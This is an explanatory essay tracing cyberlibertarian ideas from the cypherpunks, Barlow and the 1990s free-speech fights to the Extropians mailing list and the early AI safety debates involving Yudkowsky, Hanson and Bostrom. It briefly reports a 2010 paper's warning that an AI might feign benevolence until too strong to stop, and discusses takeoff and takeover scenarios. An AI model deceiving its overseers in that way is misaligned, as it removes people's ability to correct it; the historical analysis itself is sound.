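# Cyberlibertarian ideas in the politics of AI safety and acceleration

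## Cyberlibertarianism and the groups that argue over AI

Cyberlibertarianism is the view that digital technology is, or should be, largely beyond government control, and that its spread makes people freer. It took its familiar form in the United States between about 1988 and 1996, among programmers, investors, writers and lawyers who expected computer networks to weaken governments and other large institutions. USC's *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025), a university course text, places its origins in the "cultural and technological ferment" of Silicon Valley. Few of its adherents called themselves cyberlibertarians, a term that came from a critic, the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner. People on several sides of the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) now use their arguments that governments cannot stop software from spreading, that publishing code is a form of speech, and that a technology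 is safer in many hands than under central control.

The definition combines several claims, and a person can hold one without the rest. The claim that governments cannot control networks is a prediction, while the claim that they should not is a political judgement. The claim that the spread of the technology makes people freer is a forecast, and it could be wrong even if governments did lose control. The founding texts differ considerably in how much they emphasise each claim.

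### The founding texts

The earliest came from Timothy May, a former engineer at the chipmaker Intel. He wrote the one-page *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) in mid-1988, handed it round at cryptography and hacker conferences, and read it aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, activists who wanted to protect privacy and limit state power by writing and publishing encryption software. Its opening line, about a specter haunting the modern world, copies the *Communist Manifesto*. May later explained in *Cyphernomicon*, a compendium of cypherpunk thinking, that the mimicry was ironic.

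The argument starts from public-key encryption, which academic cryptographers had published in the 1970s. Each user has one key to give out and another to keep secret. Anyone can use the first to encrypt a message that only the holder of the second can read, so two strangers can communicate secretly without meeting first. If the encrypted messages also pass through a chain of relays, an observer cannot tell who is writing to whom. Digital signatures let a person build a reputation under a false name. May reasoned that these tools together would let people trade and make contracts without knowing each other's legal identity, and that the state would then lose much of its ability to tax and regulate them.

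May thought this would do some harm. He expected the state to object by citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders, and conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid". The manifesto lists markets for assassination among the likely results. But May argued that none of this would halt the spread of the technology. His case rests mostly on that prediction, and would be much weaker if governments could slow the software's spread.

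Eric Hughes, who founded the cypherpunks with May, gave the group a more ordinary liberal purpose. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, which he dated 9 March 1993, defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Cash gives a buyer that power because the shopkeeper need not know who is paying, but electronic payment removes it unless the system is anonymous. Hughes expected neither governments nor corporations to build an anonymous system, since both gain from knowing about people, and concluded that volunteers would have to do it: "Cypherpunks write code." They would give the code away worldwide, because laws stop at a nation's border and nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. Hughes also wrote that privacy needs a social contract and the cooperation of other people, which differs considerably from May's vision of a collapsing state.

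A third text, *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), came from Washington. The Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to the Republican congressman Newt Gingrich, published it in August 1994 and credited it to the technology investor Esther Dyson, the conservative writer George Gilder, Ronald Reagan's former science adviser George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. The text borrowed Toffler's scheme of history, in which a First Wave of farming and a Second Wave of industry give way to a Third Wave of knowledge. In its account, mass production rewarded standard goods and the bureaucracies that managed them, but information costs almost nothing to copy and firms can tailor it to each customer, so the advantage of size shrinks and society becomes too complex for any central planner.

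They concluded from this that government should define clear property rights in cyberspace, including rights in the radio spectrum, replace controls on telephone and cable prices with antitrust law, and let firms write off computers faster for tax. They proposed asking whether each policy centralises control, and counting it against the policy if it does. Their list of Second Wave mistakes includes putting a "clipper chip" in every computer to let the government read encrypted messages.

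The programme is less hostile to the state than its reputation suggests. Dyson and colleagues thought a Third Wave government might be half the size of the existing one, but they also wrote that the transition would need a level of government activity "not seen since the New Deal". They quoted the novelist Ayn Rand at length to support the principle that protecting property is a proper task of government. The text is almost entirely about what governments should do and hardly depends on their being powerless.

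John Perry Barlow's text is the most famous and the least like a programme. Barlow was a retired Wyoming rancher, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *John Perry Barlow* records, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has defended civil liberties online since 1990. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) addressed the governments of the industrial world as "you weary giants of flesh and steel" and told them they had no sovereignty where the users of networks gathered. He argued that governments derive their powers from the consent of the governed, and that nobody online had consented. He also argued that law works by force on bodies and objects, which cyberspace does not contain, so order there would have to grow out of "ethics, enlightened self-interest, and the commonweal".

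The second ground has an obvious gap, which Barlow partly admits when he accepts that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. Users and the engineers who keep the machines running have bodies, and the machines themselves are in some government's territory. A court that can fine a company or jail its managers can therefore enforce the law online.

Barlow wrote the declaration at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it spread rapidly from site to site, as Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* recounts. Ten years later, Cato Unbound's *I Still Believe* (2006) included Barlow's own question about whether the utopian promise of "those foolish '90's" had come true in any useful way, or whether governments, the declaration's "weary giants", had imposed their authority "without much inconvenience".

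### The Communications Decency Act, Reno and Section 230

The Declaration responded to the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act that President Bill Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. The Decency Act made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material over a network to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. The penalty was a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. A speaker could escape liability by making good-faith efforts to keep minors out, for example by asking for a credit card number.

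In the letter that accompanied the Declaration, Barlow told readers that the Act set a $250,000 penalty for saying "shit", or any of the other words forbidden in broadcasting, online. This was a poor summary of the law, which depended on context and on whether minors were involved, but it reflected a real weakness. The Act did not define "indecent", and someone posting to an open forum in 1996 had no practical way of knowing that every reader was an adult.

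The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led a coalition that included EFF and challenged the Act in court. In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions. The government had relied on earlier cases that allowed limits on indecent broadcasts and on the sale of sexual magazines to children. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, wrote that the reasons for regulating broadcasting did not apply to the internet. Radio and television had a long history of licensing, frequencies were limited, and a listener could come upon a programme by accident. Speech on the internet therefore deserved full First Amendment protection. Stevens found that the Act suppressed much speech that adults had a right to send and receive, and that its vague terms would deter people from speaking. Parents' use of filtering software might protect children while restricting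 less speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and Chief Justice William Rehnquist would have kept the law for messages sent only to people the sender knew to be minors. The ban on obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, stayed in force.

*Reno* gave Barlow's allies most of what they wanted, but on grounds that are hard to reconcile with the Declaration. The network was still subject to the state, and it was protected because one branch of government applied an eighteenth-century constitution to it and ordered another to stop enforcing the law. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and the part of *Reno* that relied on how costly and crude such checks were in 1997 has since lost some force.

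Section 230 of the Act survived because nobody in the case had challenged it. Congressmen Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had written it in response to two court rulings. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but did not review. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because Prodigy moderated its boards. Perversely, the rulings exposed a company that moderated its service to more legal risk than one that did not.

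Section 230 removed that risk through two protections. The first is that a service or user is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The second is that a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. In November 1997, a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that the first protection covered even a company that already knew about a defamatory post, and most courts adopted this broad reading. Because that protection applies only to information that another party supplies, it does not clearly cover text that a company's own AI model composes.

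Congress also wrote into Section 230 a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The phrase resembles the language of the Magna Carta, yet Section 230 is a statute that works by limiting what state courts may do. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton administration similarly preferred to let private firms lead. The network's defenders won their most durable protections of the 1990s from courts and legislatures, using lawyers and lobbyists.

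### The critics

Winner (1997), in *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community*, named the outlook and identified four elements in it. The first is technological determinism, the belief that digital technology drives social change along a course that people can only adapt to. The second and third are radical individualism and faith in free markets. The fourth is a promise that the result will nonetheless be a decentralised, democratic and harmonious community. Winner objected that the first three elements need not produce the fourth, because nothing ensures that power ends up spread out if nobody may steer the technology.

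Winner's best evidence comes from the Magna Carta. It defines ownership by the people as private ownership a few words before declaring that "Government does not own cyberspace, the people do", so it is not calling for a commons. The owners who matter most in its proposals are telephone and cable companies. The Magna Carta praises competition for pages, but then objects to federal rules that would force those two industries to compete, and calls such rules "socially elitist". Winner saw in this a habit of taking freedoms that suit individuals and giving them to enormous firms. His criticism is right about the Magna Carta but does not fit Hughes, who distrusted corporations and governments alike and wanted encryption to keep people's affairs private from both.

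Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, had made a related attack in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". They wanted to explain how hippies and entrepreneurs had come to share a creed. Both groups disliked the state, hippies because it policed private life and entrepreneurs because it taxed and regulated business. Their belief in technological determinism let them put off deciding what to do with their freedom. Radicals could expect an electronic public square and investors an electronic marketplace, and for the time being both could pursue their hopes with the same machines. Barbrook and Cameron added that California's computer industry owed a great deal to defence contracts and public universities, so its own history was evidence against the creed.

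Two other scholars locate the source elsewhere. In *Cyberspace as the New Frontier*, Turner traces the talk of an electronic frontier to a particular community of firms, consultants and academics, whose flexible working lives it described rather well. He also cites the sociologist Manuel Castells's finding that workers in networked companies become "both more autonomous and less powerful". In *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, Thomas Streeter argues that an important part of internet libertarianism rests more on a romantic idea of the individual as an explorer seeking self-expression than on the calculating consumer of conservative economics. Barlow fits that romantic description far better than Gilder does, a difference that matters for the most sweeping of the critiques.

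David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture who died in 2023, argued in *Cyberlibertarianism: The Right-Wing Politics of Digital Technology* (2024) that the ideology belongs to the right even when people on the left hold it. Golumbia had outlined the argument in a Jacobin article, *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left* (2013), which held that someone who believes code will save the world has little use for direct political engagement, whatever their views on equality. The book starts with a narrow core belief, that elected governments either cannot or should not supervise digital technology. Golumbia noted that adherents alternate between saying governments cannot regulate the technology and saying they must not, although there would be little point in forbidding regulation if it were impossible. The book then broadens its focus to a style of argument in which words such as "open",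 "free" and "democratize" close off debate. Golumbia held that people who repeat these words help weaken the only institutions strong enough to restrain large companies, and so serve the right without meaning to.

Alexander Galloway, a media theorist who sympathises with the project, thinks the evidence is strong taken as a whole. In *The Uses of Disorder*, he finds that the book shows, person by person, how many leading figures of the computer revolution were proud right-wingers or admirers of Rand, and how campaigns in the name of internet freedom tended to help Silicon Valley against older industries such as Hollywood. However, he also observes that many of the book's targets are "mainline liberals" and describe themselves that way. The book can include them only by using "liberal" in John Locke's sense, for a believer in individual liberty, private property and markets. Readers will accept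 the label for Elon Musk or Peter Thiel, but Galloway finds the case "more labored" for the writer Cory Doctorow or the researcher danah boyd.

Patrick Anderson, who writes about the cypherpunks, is much harsher. In a Logos review, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, Anderson objects that the book groups together Facebook, Google, the ACLU, Wikipedia, Edward Snowden, the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin and the law professor Tim Wu, among others, treating activists and the corporations they fight as one phenomenon. Anderson is not a neutral judge, since the book attacks one of Anderson's own articles. Some of the mistakes the review identifies, such as a confusion between two surveillance lawsuits, do not weaken Golumbia's reading of the Magna Carta or of Barlow.

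Two of the objections are more fundamental. Golumbia calls cyberlibertarianism "inchoate", meaning that its leading adherents often hide their politics, and Anderson replies that a critic who assumes this never has to deal with what people say. The assumption also makes the thesis very hard to refute, because a declared socialist who likes encryption confirms it as much as a declared libertarian does. The second objection is that the list includes supporters of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, which was named by the scholar Wu. Net neutrality is a government regulation of large companies, so a definition that counts its supporters as opponents of regulation misdescribes what they want governments to do.

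The narrow core of Golumbia's concept holds up reasonably well. It describes a belief that a person can hold or reject, and it closely fits May and Barlow. The claim that everyone who uses some of the same vocabulary thereby serves the political right needs separate evidence in each case. If a policy benefits Google, that is weak evidence about the politics of the people who asked for it.

### EFF and the free-market groups

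The Magna Carta contains an early test of whether EFF and the free-market camp wanted the same thing. In November 1993 Mitch Kapor, another of EFF's founders, and Jerry Berman, its executive director, had argued in the *New York Times* for an "open platform" network that would carry as much traffic out of people's homes as into them. They wrote that such a network could be open to everyone who wished to speak or publish if it were "properly constructed and regulated". They feared that companies left to themselves would build networks with plenty of capacity for delivering films and little for everything else.

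Dyson and colleagues quoted the passage and asked whether incentives for EFF's open network would harm the rights of those already building thousands of closed ones. They argued that personal computers had reached the public without a subsidy or a plan because government had stayed out of the way, and that the quickest route to universal access was to let cable and telephone companies combine their lines. They conceded that antitrust raised real problems for which "no sensible framework exists today". Both sides wanted a two-way network open to ordinary people, but they disagreed about whether the danger came from regulators or from the companies that owned the lines.

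People in the two camps associated with each other despite the disagreement. The Magna Carta quotes Barlow with approval on how creators might earn a living without copyright. Dyson later chaired EFF's board in the mid-1990s. In 2006 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, invited Barlow to a discussion alongside the open-source programmer Eric Raymond, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* records. The two camps agreed entirely on the Clipper Chip. Both opposed government attempts to read or censor what people wrote, but they often disagreed about how much power a company should have.

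### The groups in today's disputes

Five groups carry these arguments into AI policy.

Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly. The best known belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and opposes most restrictions on AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed an alternative called defensive acceleration (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

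Like the free software and open-source movements they came from, open-source advocates want software that anyone may study, change and share. In AI, they mostly defend open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code are not public.

Civil liberties groups such as EFF, the ACLU and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) defend speech and privacy, usually in court. Besides *Reno*, they can draw on the "code as speech" argument, which holds that the First Amendment protects writing and publishing software. Daniel Bernstein's 1990s lawsuit over encryption exports made this argument famous.

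Free-market libertarians, at think tanks such as Cato and the R Street Institute, oppose most economic regulation. Their usual phrase is "permissionless innovation", which means that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone can show that it would do serious harm. The phrase is the title of a short manifesto that Adam Thierer, now at R Street, announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2014).

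AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm, including the loss of human control over it, and how to prevent that. They are united more by this concern than by political views, and they disagree about regulation and open-weight models.

Membership overlaps, and a programmer who donates to EFF may also work on AI safety and vote for a free-market party.

### How to tell influence from resemblance

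A present-day group that makes an argument similar to Barlow's or May's could have taken it from them or reached it independently. Three kinds of evidence can show a connection.

One kind of evidence is that the same people took part in both disputes. In November 1993 a subscriber to the mailing list of the Extropians, a mostly libertarian movement that wanted technology to remove human limits such as ageing, asked what its members should do about government. May (1993) replied that some of them expected strong cryptography to make the power of the state decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly". May was writing to both cypherpunks and Extropians, which is more direct evidence of a link than similar wording would be. Evidence of this kind shows that an idea could have passed between the groups, but not that it arrived unchanged or that someone who held it still believed it twenty years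 later.

A citation is another kind of evidence. A brief about AI that relies on *Reno* proves that the lawyer used a 1990s precedent, but lawyers cite whatever helps, and the client may have wanted the same result for purely commercial reasons. Circulation is weaker evidence still. Moore (1995), in *Magna Carta Analyzed*, sent the cypherpunks' mailing list a detailed analysis of the think tank's text within months of its release. Members could therefore read about the text, but this doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

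The last is an analogy that the participants draw themselves. If an opponent of location checks on AI chips calls the checks a new Clipper Chip, the older fight is shaping how that person sees the newer one, even if the comparison is bad.

Resemblance alone does not show influence. Galloway, who regrets that Golumbia's book leaves out AI, argues that current AI is "inherently cyberlibertarian" because it depends on huge stocks of data free of copyright restrictions. That may be a fair description of what AI companies want, but it does not show that any of them learned it from Barlow. A company that would otherwise have to pay for its data already has a financial reason to dislike copyright. Shared older sources also make influence hard to establish. In the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age, Dyson and colleagues took their account of competition from the economist Joseph Schumpeter and their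 view of property from Rand. A think-tank writer in 2026 can read both directly without having heard of the Magna Carta.

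## The Extropians mailing list and the beginnings of AI safety

In the late 1990s, several founders of AI safety were on the same mailing list as people who now reject most of the field's recommendations. The list belonged to the Extropians, whose leading figure was the philosopher Max More. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalls that he and another graduate student started the movement's Extropy Institute with no money. The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians had T-shirts, a special handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!", and that More had changed his name from Max O'Connor.

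*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a list of notable members that includes Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the best-known book on superintelligence, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Julian Assange of WikiLeaks. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the arguments in 1996 at age 17 and now campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI. Max More later championed a "Proactionary Principle" against precautionary regulation. Effective accelerationism came a generation later, and its co-founder Guillaume Verdon named his computing company Extropic.

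### More's principles

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five commitments, and most of the politics was in the one called "spontaneous order". A spontaneous order is a pattern that emerges when many people follow their own plans and nobody designs the whole. The usual example is a market, where prices combine scattered knowledge that no single planner has. More concluded that Extropians had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts". He listed democracy with feudalism and authoritarianism among the systems that humanity was leaving behind, and expected power to be spread among autonomous agents coordinated by the market. His recommended books included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, David Friedman's case for a society without a state, and a work by Alvin Toffler, whose name is on the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age. He told the Ottawa Citizen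 (1995) that private ownership, even of the air, would help the environment.

More was less definite about dangerous inventions. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and, a few lines later, "surging ahead". His strongest words against the state were about self-experimentation. He wanted people to judge for themselves the risks of trying drugs or implants on their own bodies. That principle doesn't settle what to do about a machine that might kill people who never agreed to the experiment, and the list's later quarrels over AI were largely about such machines.

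Spontaneous order did not last long as an official principle. On 19 August 1996, less than a month after posting the text, More (1996) told the list he would drop it. He wrote that few people understood the idea without a background in theory, and that it might suggest Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", but *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) had "Open Society" and "Self-Direction" instead. This version endorsed the rule of law and accepted that people could pursue Extropian goals under many kinds of open social order. More still rejected coercive control by experts, but someone who wanted a modest welfare state could now accept the principles.

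### The overlap with the cypherpunks

Other cypherpunks besides Timothy May wrote to the Extropians. Hal Finney, who helped develop the encryption program PGP, often posted about subjects ranging from cryonics to machine intelligence. Nick Szabo, who proposed self-executing "smart contracts", and Wei Dai, who proposed an electronic currency called b-money, also took part. Giulio Prisco, a long-time member, recalls in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that "a strong Libertarian stance" informed the list's early discussions of cryptography, although much of what was said was technical.

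Members have since made large claims for this circle. More's comment credits "Hal Finney and several other extropians" with creating Bitcoin. Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction, but he, Szabo and Dai all denied being Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor, whose identity has never been established. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a post by a former administrator of the list, presents Bitcoin, the rationalist movement, prediction markets and research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as expressions of one set of assumptions. Dai's career is firmer evidence for a narrower link, since it shows that at least one designer of cypherpunk money became a regular in the community from which much of AI safety grew. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai told subscribers to his own list that he now spent most of his online discussion time at Less Wrong, the rationalist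 blog that Yudkowsky founded, where he was writing about decision theory.

The least evidence survives from the years when the list was most libertarian. Finney regretted that members had lost much of the early archive because of a policy of near-secrecy. The main surviving collection begins in 1996, when More was already softening the Extropian principles.

### Takeoff speed: Hanson and Yudkowsky in 1998

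Extropians used "the Singularity" for the moment when technology produces minds smarter than human ones, after which prediction becomes very hard. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term this meaning. In 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the concept. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge and anyone else interested then debated it on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. One of the invited *comments on Vinge's Singularity* mocked hopes of this kind, including the belief that encrypting every message would bring "ultimate freedom and privacy for everyone".

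*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) contains the central exchange. On 18 September Hanson called Yudkowsky's model the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In this model, researchers double the speed of computers every two years until computers as clever as humans take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power would in theory become infinite.

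Hanson objected that the model made the pace of improvement proportional to the thinking devoted to it, and that history did not support this. The world's population had tripled since 1930 and far more people worked on computer hardware, yet doubling times had not shrunk in proportion. He also did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the time to the next doubling. Earlier in the debate, Finney had suggested that laboratories might soon produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true of economic growth.

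Yudkowsky answered the same day. He conceded that the doubling story was an illustration, not a plausible future, but argued that once technology can improve intelligence, each advance helps produce the next and human history is no longer a guide. With enough computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years, and the Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". He wrote that he believed it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

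Hanson won the argument about the model, since its author gave it up, but he did not refute the general point about feedback. When asked for odds, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as most likely and no Singularity at all as second most likely. Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend such estimates. The dispute resumed on Hanson's blog in 2008, and a later book by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects the posts and a live debate from 2011.

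The question has political consequences, which may be why it has lasted. If machine intelligence improves gradually across many firms, then competitors, courts and customers have time to correct mistakes, and More's trust in decentralised order looks reasonable. But if one project can pull ahead of everyone else within a day, its builders decide for the whole world before markets can respond.

### Bostrom's singleton

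Bostrom took that second possibility seriously. In November 1998 he explained his idea of a "singleton" by contrasting it with the scenario in a paper by Hanson, where rival colonists race through space and burn up resources that everyone could have shared. A singleton would avoid this waste. It need not be a single mind, and Bostrom left its purpose open; it might exist only to let people pursue their aims without coercion. A week later he discussed the phrase "Noncoercive world government" with another subscriber, Peter McCluskey. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

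The idea of a singleton was close to heresy on a list whose founding text praised power "shared among autonomous agents", but Bostrom offered it as a way of describing possible futures, not as a manifesto. He and Hanson both reasoned about competition as economists would. Hanson expected competition to continue after machine intelligence arrived and doubted that one project would leap past the rest. Bostrom asked what might happen if competition ended, and whether some kinds were worth ending.

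### Yudkowsky from enthusiasm to alarm

Yudkowsky began as the list's most impatient accelerationist. When he announced his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* in November 1996, he gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Two weeks later Yudkowsky (1996) explained why he was not worried about "the Powers", his name for the minds that would result. He argued that an intelligent mind asks what each of its goals is for, and eventually looks for one that needs no further justification. He thought that if such a goal existed it would hold for every mind, just as an explanation of consciousness would have to. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore find it and act on it. He considered it dangerous to build in rules to protect humans, because the rules might interfere with this reasoning. "So yeah, the Powers will be ethical and they won't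 knock us off," he concluded. He added that if life had no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he didn't care whether machines ground people up for spare atoms.

The argument depends on the existence of a goal that any intelligent mind would adopt just by understanding it. Bostrom would not stake human survival on that. On 7 December 1998, he defended what is now the ordinary position in AI safety. Bostrom (1998) proposed that the builders of a superintelligence should define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the machine a strong desire to follow it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong. "Then possibly we're fucked," Bostrom replied, but he thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause letting humans overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky called it immoral to make sure that the machines were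 kind to people. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard while it was still slow and get into the driver's seat.

Yudkowsky already feared nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he posted to the list on 1 January 2000, describes nanotechnological warfare as the most likely cause of human extinction and AI as the means of preventing it. He worried that AI might arrive too late. The plan sets a target of 2010, preferably 2005, for a "seed AI" that could rewrite itself until it surpassed humans. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, like Linux, because the job was too big for any one team and good ideas would attract more programmers.

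According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His 1996 argument had depended on the assumption that it would. If intelligence does not guarantee good goals, a very capable machine with the wrong goals is dangerous, and rushing to build it increases the danger. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a text of nearly 300 pages, was already about designing a machine to be benevolent.

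### Regulation and the encryption wars

Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI well before he changed it about governments. On 1 September 1999, a subscriber named Edwin Evans asked the list whether anyone would really object if governments banned the machines needed for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1999) objected in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, arguing that a ban would push research into secret projects and "renegade states", out of reach of public criticism. He also warned fellow enthusiasts that if they pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" to restrain only the technology they disliked, a bill to regulate everything would follow. His email signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians".

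Yudkowsky's opponent, who wrote as den Otter, regarded conscious AI as one of the biggest dangers. Den Otter (1999) wanted to curb it, preferably without government bans. He doubted that bans would come, because there was "too much money riding on this". Yudkowsky replied, "What, you mean like with strong encryption and control of the digital economy?" The US government had spent the decade trying to restrict encryption despite the money at stake, so Yudkowsky was using the cypherpunks' fight as evidence of how governments would treat AI.

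Den Otter also brought up nuclear weapons, whose spread governments had limited with some success. Yudkowsky then narrowed his principle. He opposed suppressing research but was "fully in favor" of suppressing proliferation. Although he voted for Libertarians, he said that once the American company Zyvex had working nanotechnology, it should conquer the world to stop anyone else from getting it. The next day den Otter answered that power corrupts, that he would not trust even the United States with absolute power, and that the best way to prevent proliferation was to hold the technology back for as long as possible. He feared AI more than Yudkowsky did, but had little faith in any law against it.

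In October 2000 Brian Atkins, by then a director of Yudkowsky's new institute, borrowed the cypherpunks' central prediction to answer a suggestion that society might set up "Turing Police" to restrict AI research. He asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed, "In an era of super-strong encryption and electronic privacy (we hope)?" This is May's argument about taxes applied to AI, and it depends on the assumption that a few people with ordinary computers could build a dangerous system.

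### The Singularity Institute and its money

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Atkins and his partner Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. It was the first organisation devoted to the safety of superhuman AI, and its declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It soon dropped the open-source plan because Yudkowsky now thought a small private team might be able to build the AI.

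The plan relied on Silicon Valley millionaires to pay for most of the work, and den Otter had teased him about it, asking "have you found any millionaires to fund your project yet?" The most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a libertarian and co-founder of PayPal. Between December 2005 and February 2006 Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006. He, and later his foundation, supported it until 2015. His donations are poor evidence that his politics shaped the institute's distrust of regulation, or the reverse, though the two were compatible.

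Other donors followed. In the winter of 2010–11, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, probably the man who had asked about the ban in 1999, matched donations up to $125,000. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, by July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. By then its money came largely from people with no particular attachment to Extropian politics.

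### What survived of the libertarianism

Prediction markets survived best. In Hanson's "Idea Futures", people bet on whether a claim will prove true, and the price gives a running estimate of its probability. The proposal directly applies the theory of prices that More included among his principles. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues cited it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) as one of the methods of pooling expert opinion that could improve humanity's odds.

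Distrust of regulators also lasted, at least for a decade. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to name one regulation, in enforceable detail, that would make a safe Singularity more likely. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard (2003) replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to write the rules. He later supplied a draft at the institute's request. In *SIAI critique*, Hibbard accused the institute's members of "contempt for the democratic process". He had a point about accountability, since a private group was proposing to build something that would decide everyone's future. Yudkowsky's demand for specifics was fair too, because legislators cannot work out what to prohibit from a general fear of AI.

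By 2010 the institute saw AI as much more dangerous than it once had, but its proposed remedy had changed little. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI could destroy humanity without malice, merely by using the resources people need, and that it might pretend to be benevolent until it was too strong to stop. But they expected a restrictive global treaty to be "difficult to enforce" because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gave, and they still put their main effort into designing a friendly machine.

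Yudkowsky now asks for such a treaty. His reversal is smaller than it looks, because he opposed bans in 1999 for a practical reason, that they would fail and make things worse, and he could drop that objection when the facts changed. Atkins pictured hackers typing in private, but companies now train AI systems in enormous data centres, which a government can find. Yudkowsky had also always been willing to use force against proliferation. He has, however, given up the belief that somebody trustworthy would know how to build the machine first.

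Others kept the older suspicion of regulation. The economics writer Tabarrok argues on the EA Forum that even campaigns for specific AI rules can backfire, as happened when environmentalists won legal powers that officials then used for other purposes. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complains that people who want to slow AI cannot explain how slowing down would make development more careful. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same challenge to Hibbard, but this one is aimed at Yudkowsky's own side.

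### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Yudkowsky, the artist and transhumanist Natasha Vita-More and the researcher Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the list, debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer belongs to what he calls the "hardline pro-AI camp", describes the debate as a revival meeting at which old friends resumed the arguments of the 1990s.

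Max More stressed the danger of not building AGI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help prevent it. Yudkowsky thinks this comparison is wrong because a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including people who have not yet grown old. He now regards his Friendly AI project as a failure because developers cannot inspect the workings of modern language models well enough to know why they act as they do. He called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

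Other participants preferred several imperfect layers of protection and a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and software to defend people against hostile AI. This approach reflects More's old preference for dispersed solutions. Layered defences work only if someone can still repair them after the first serious failure, so whether they are adequate depends on the question Hanson and Yudkowsky left unsettled in 1998. Vita-More said that evening that the participants were all good people who had known each other for decades, but that they were "not aligned".

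### The TESCREAL thesis

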